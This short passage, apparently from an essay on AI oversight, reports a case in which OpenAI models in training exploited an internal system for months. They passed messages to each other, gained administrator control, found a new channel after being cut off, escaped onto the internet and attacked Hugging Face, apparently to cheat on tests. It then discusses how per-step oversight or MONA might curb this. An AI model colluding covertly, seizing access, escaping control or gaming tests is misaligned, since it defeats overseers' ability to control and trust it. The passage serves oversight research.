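At least one serious case has now developed over many steps during training. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then escaped onto the internet and attacked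 the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

An overseer who judged each action in advance might have rejected the attempts to gain control, though perhaps not the first harmless-looking messages. MONA would at least have removed the incentive to send those messages to earn later reward. The case also shows that people can miss a long exploit for months. The measured rates include only cheating that someone recognized. So as agents outperform their overseers by wider margins, ordinary training could gain more from undetected exploits, as well as from good plans that nobody understands.
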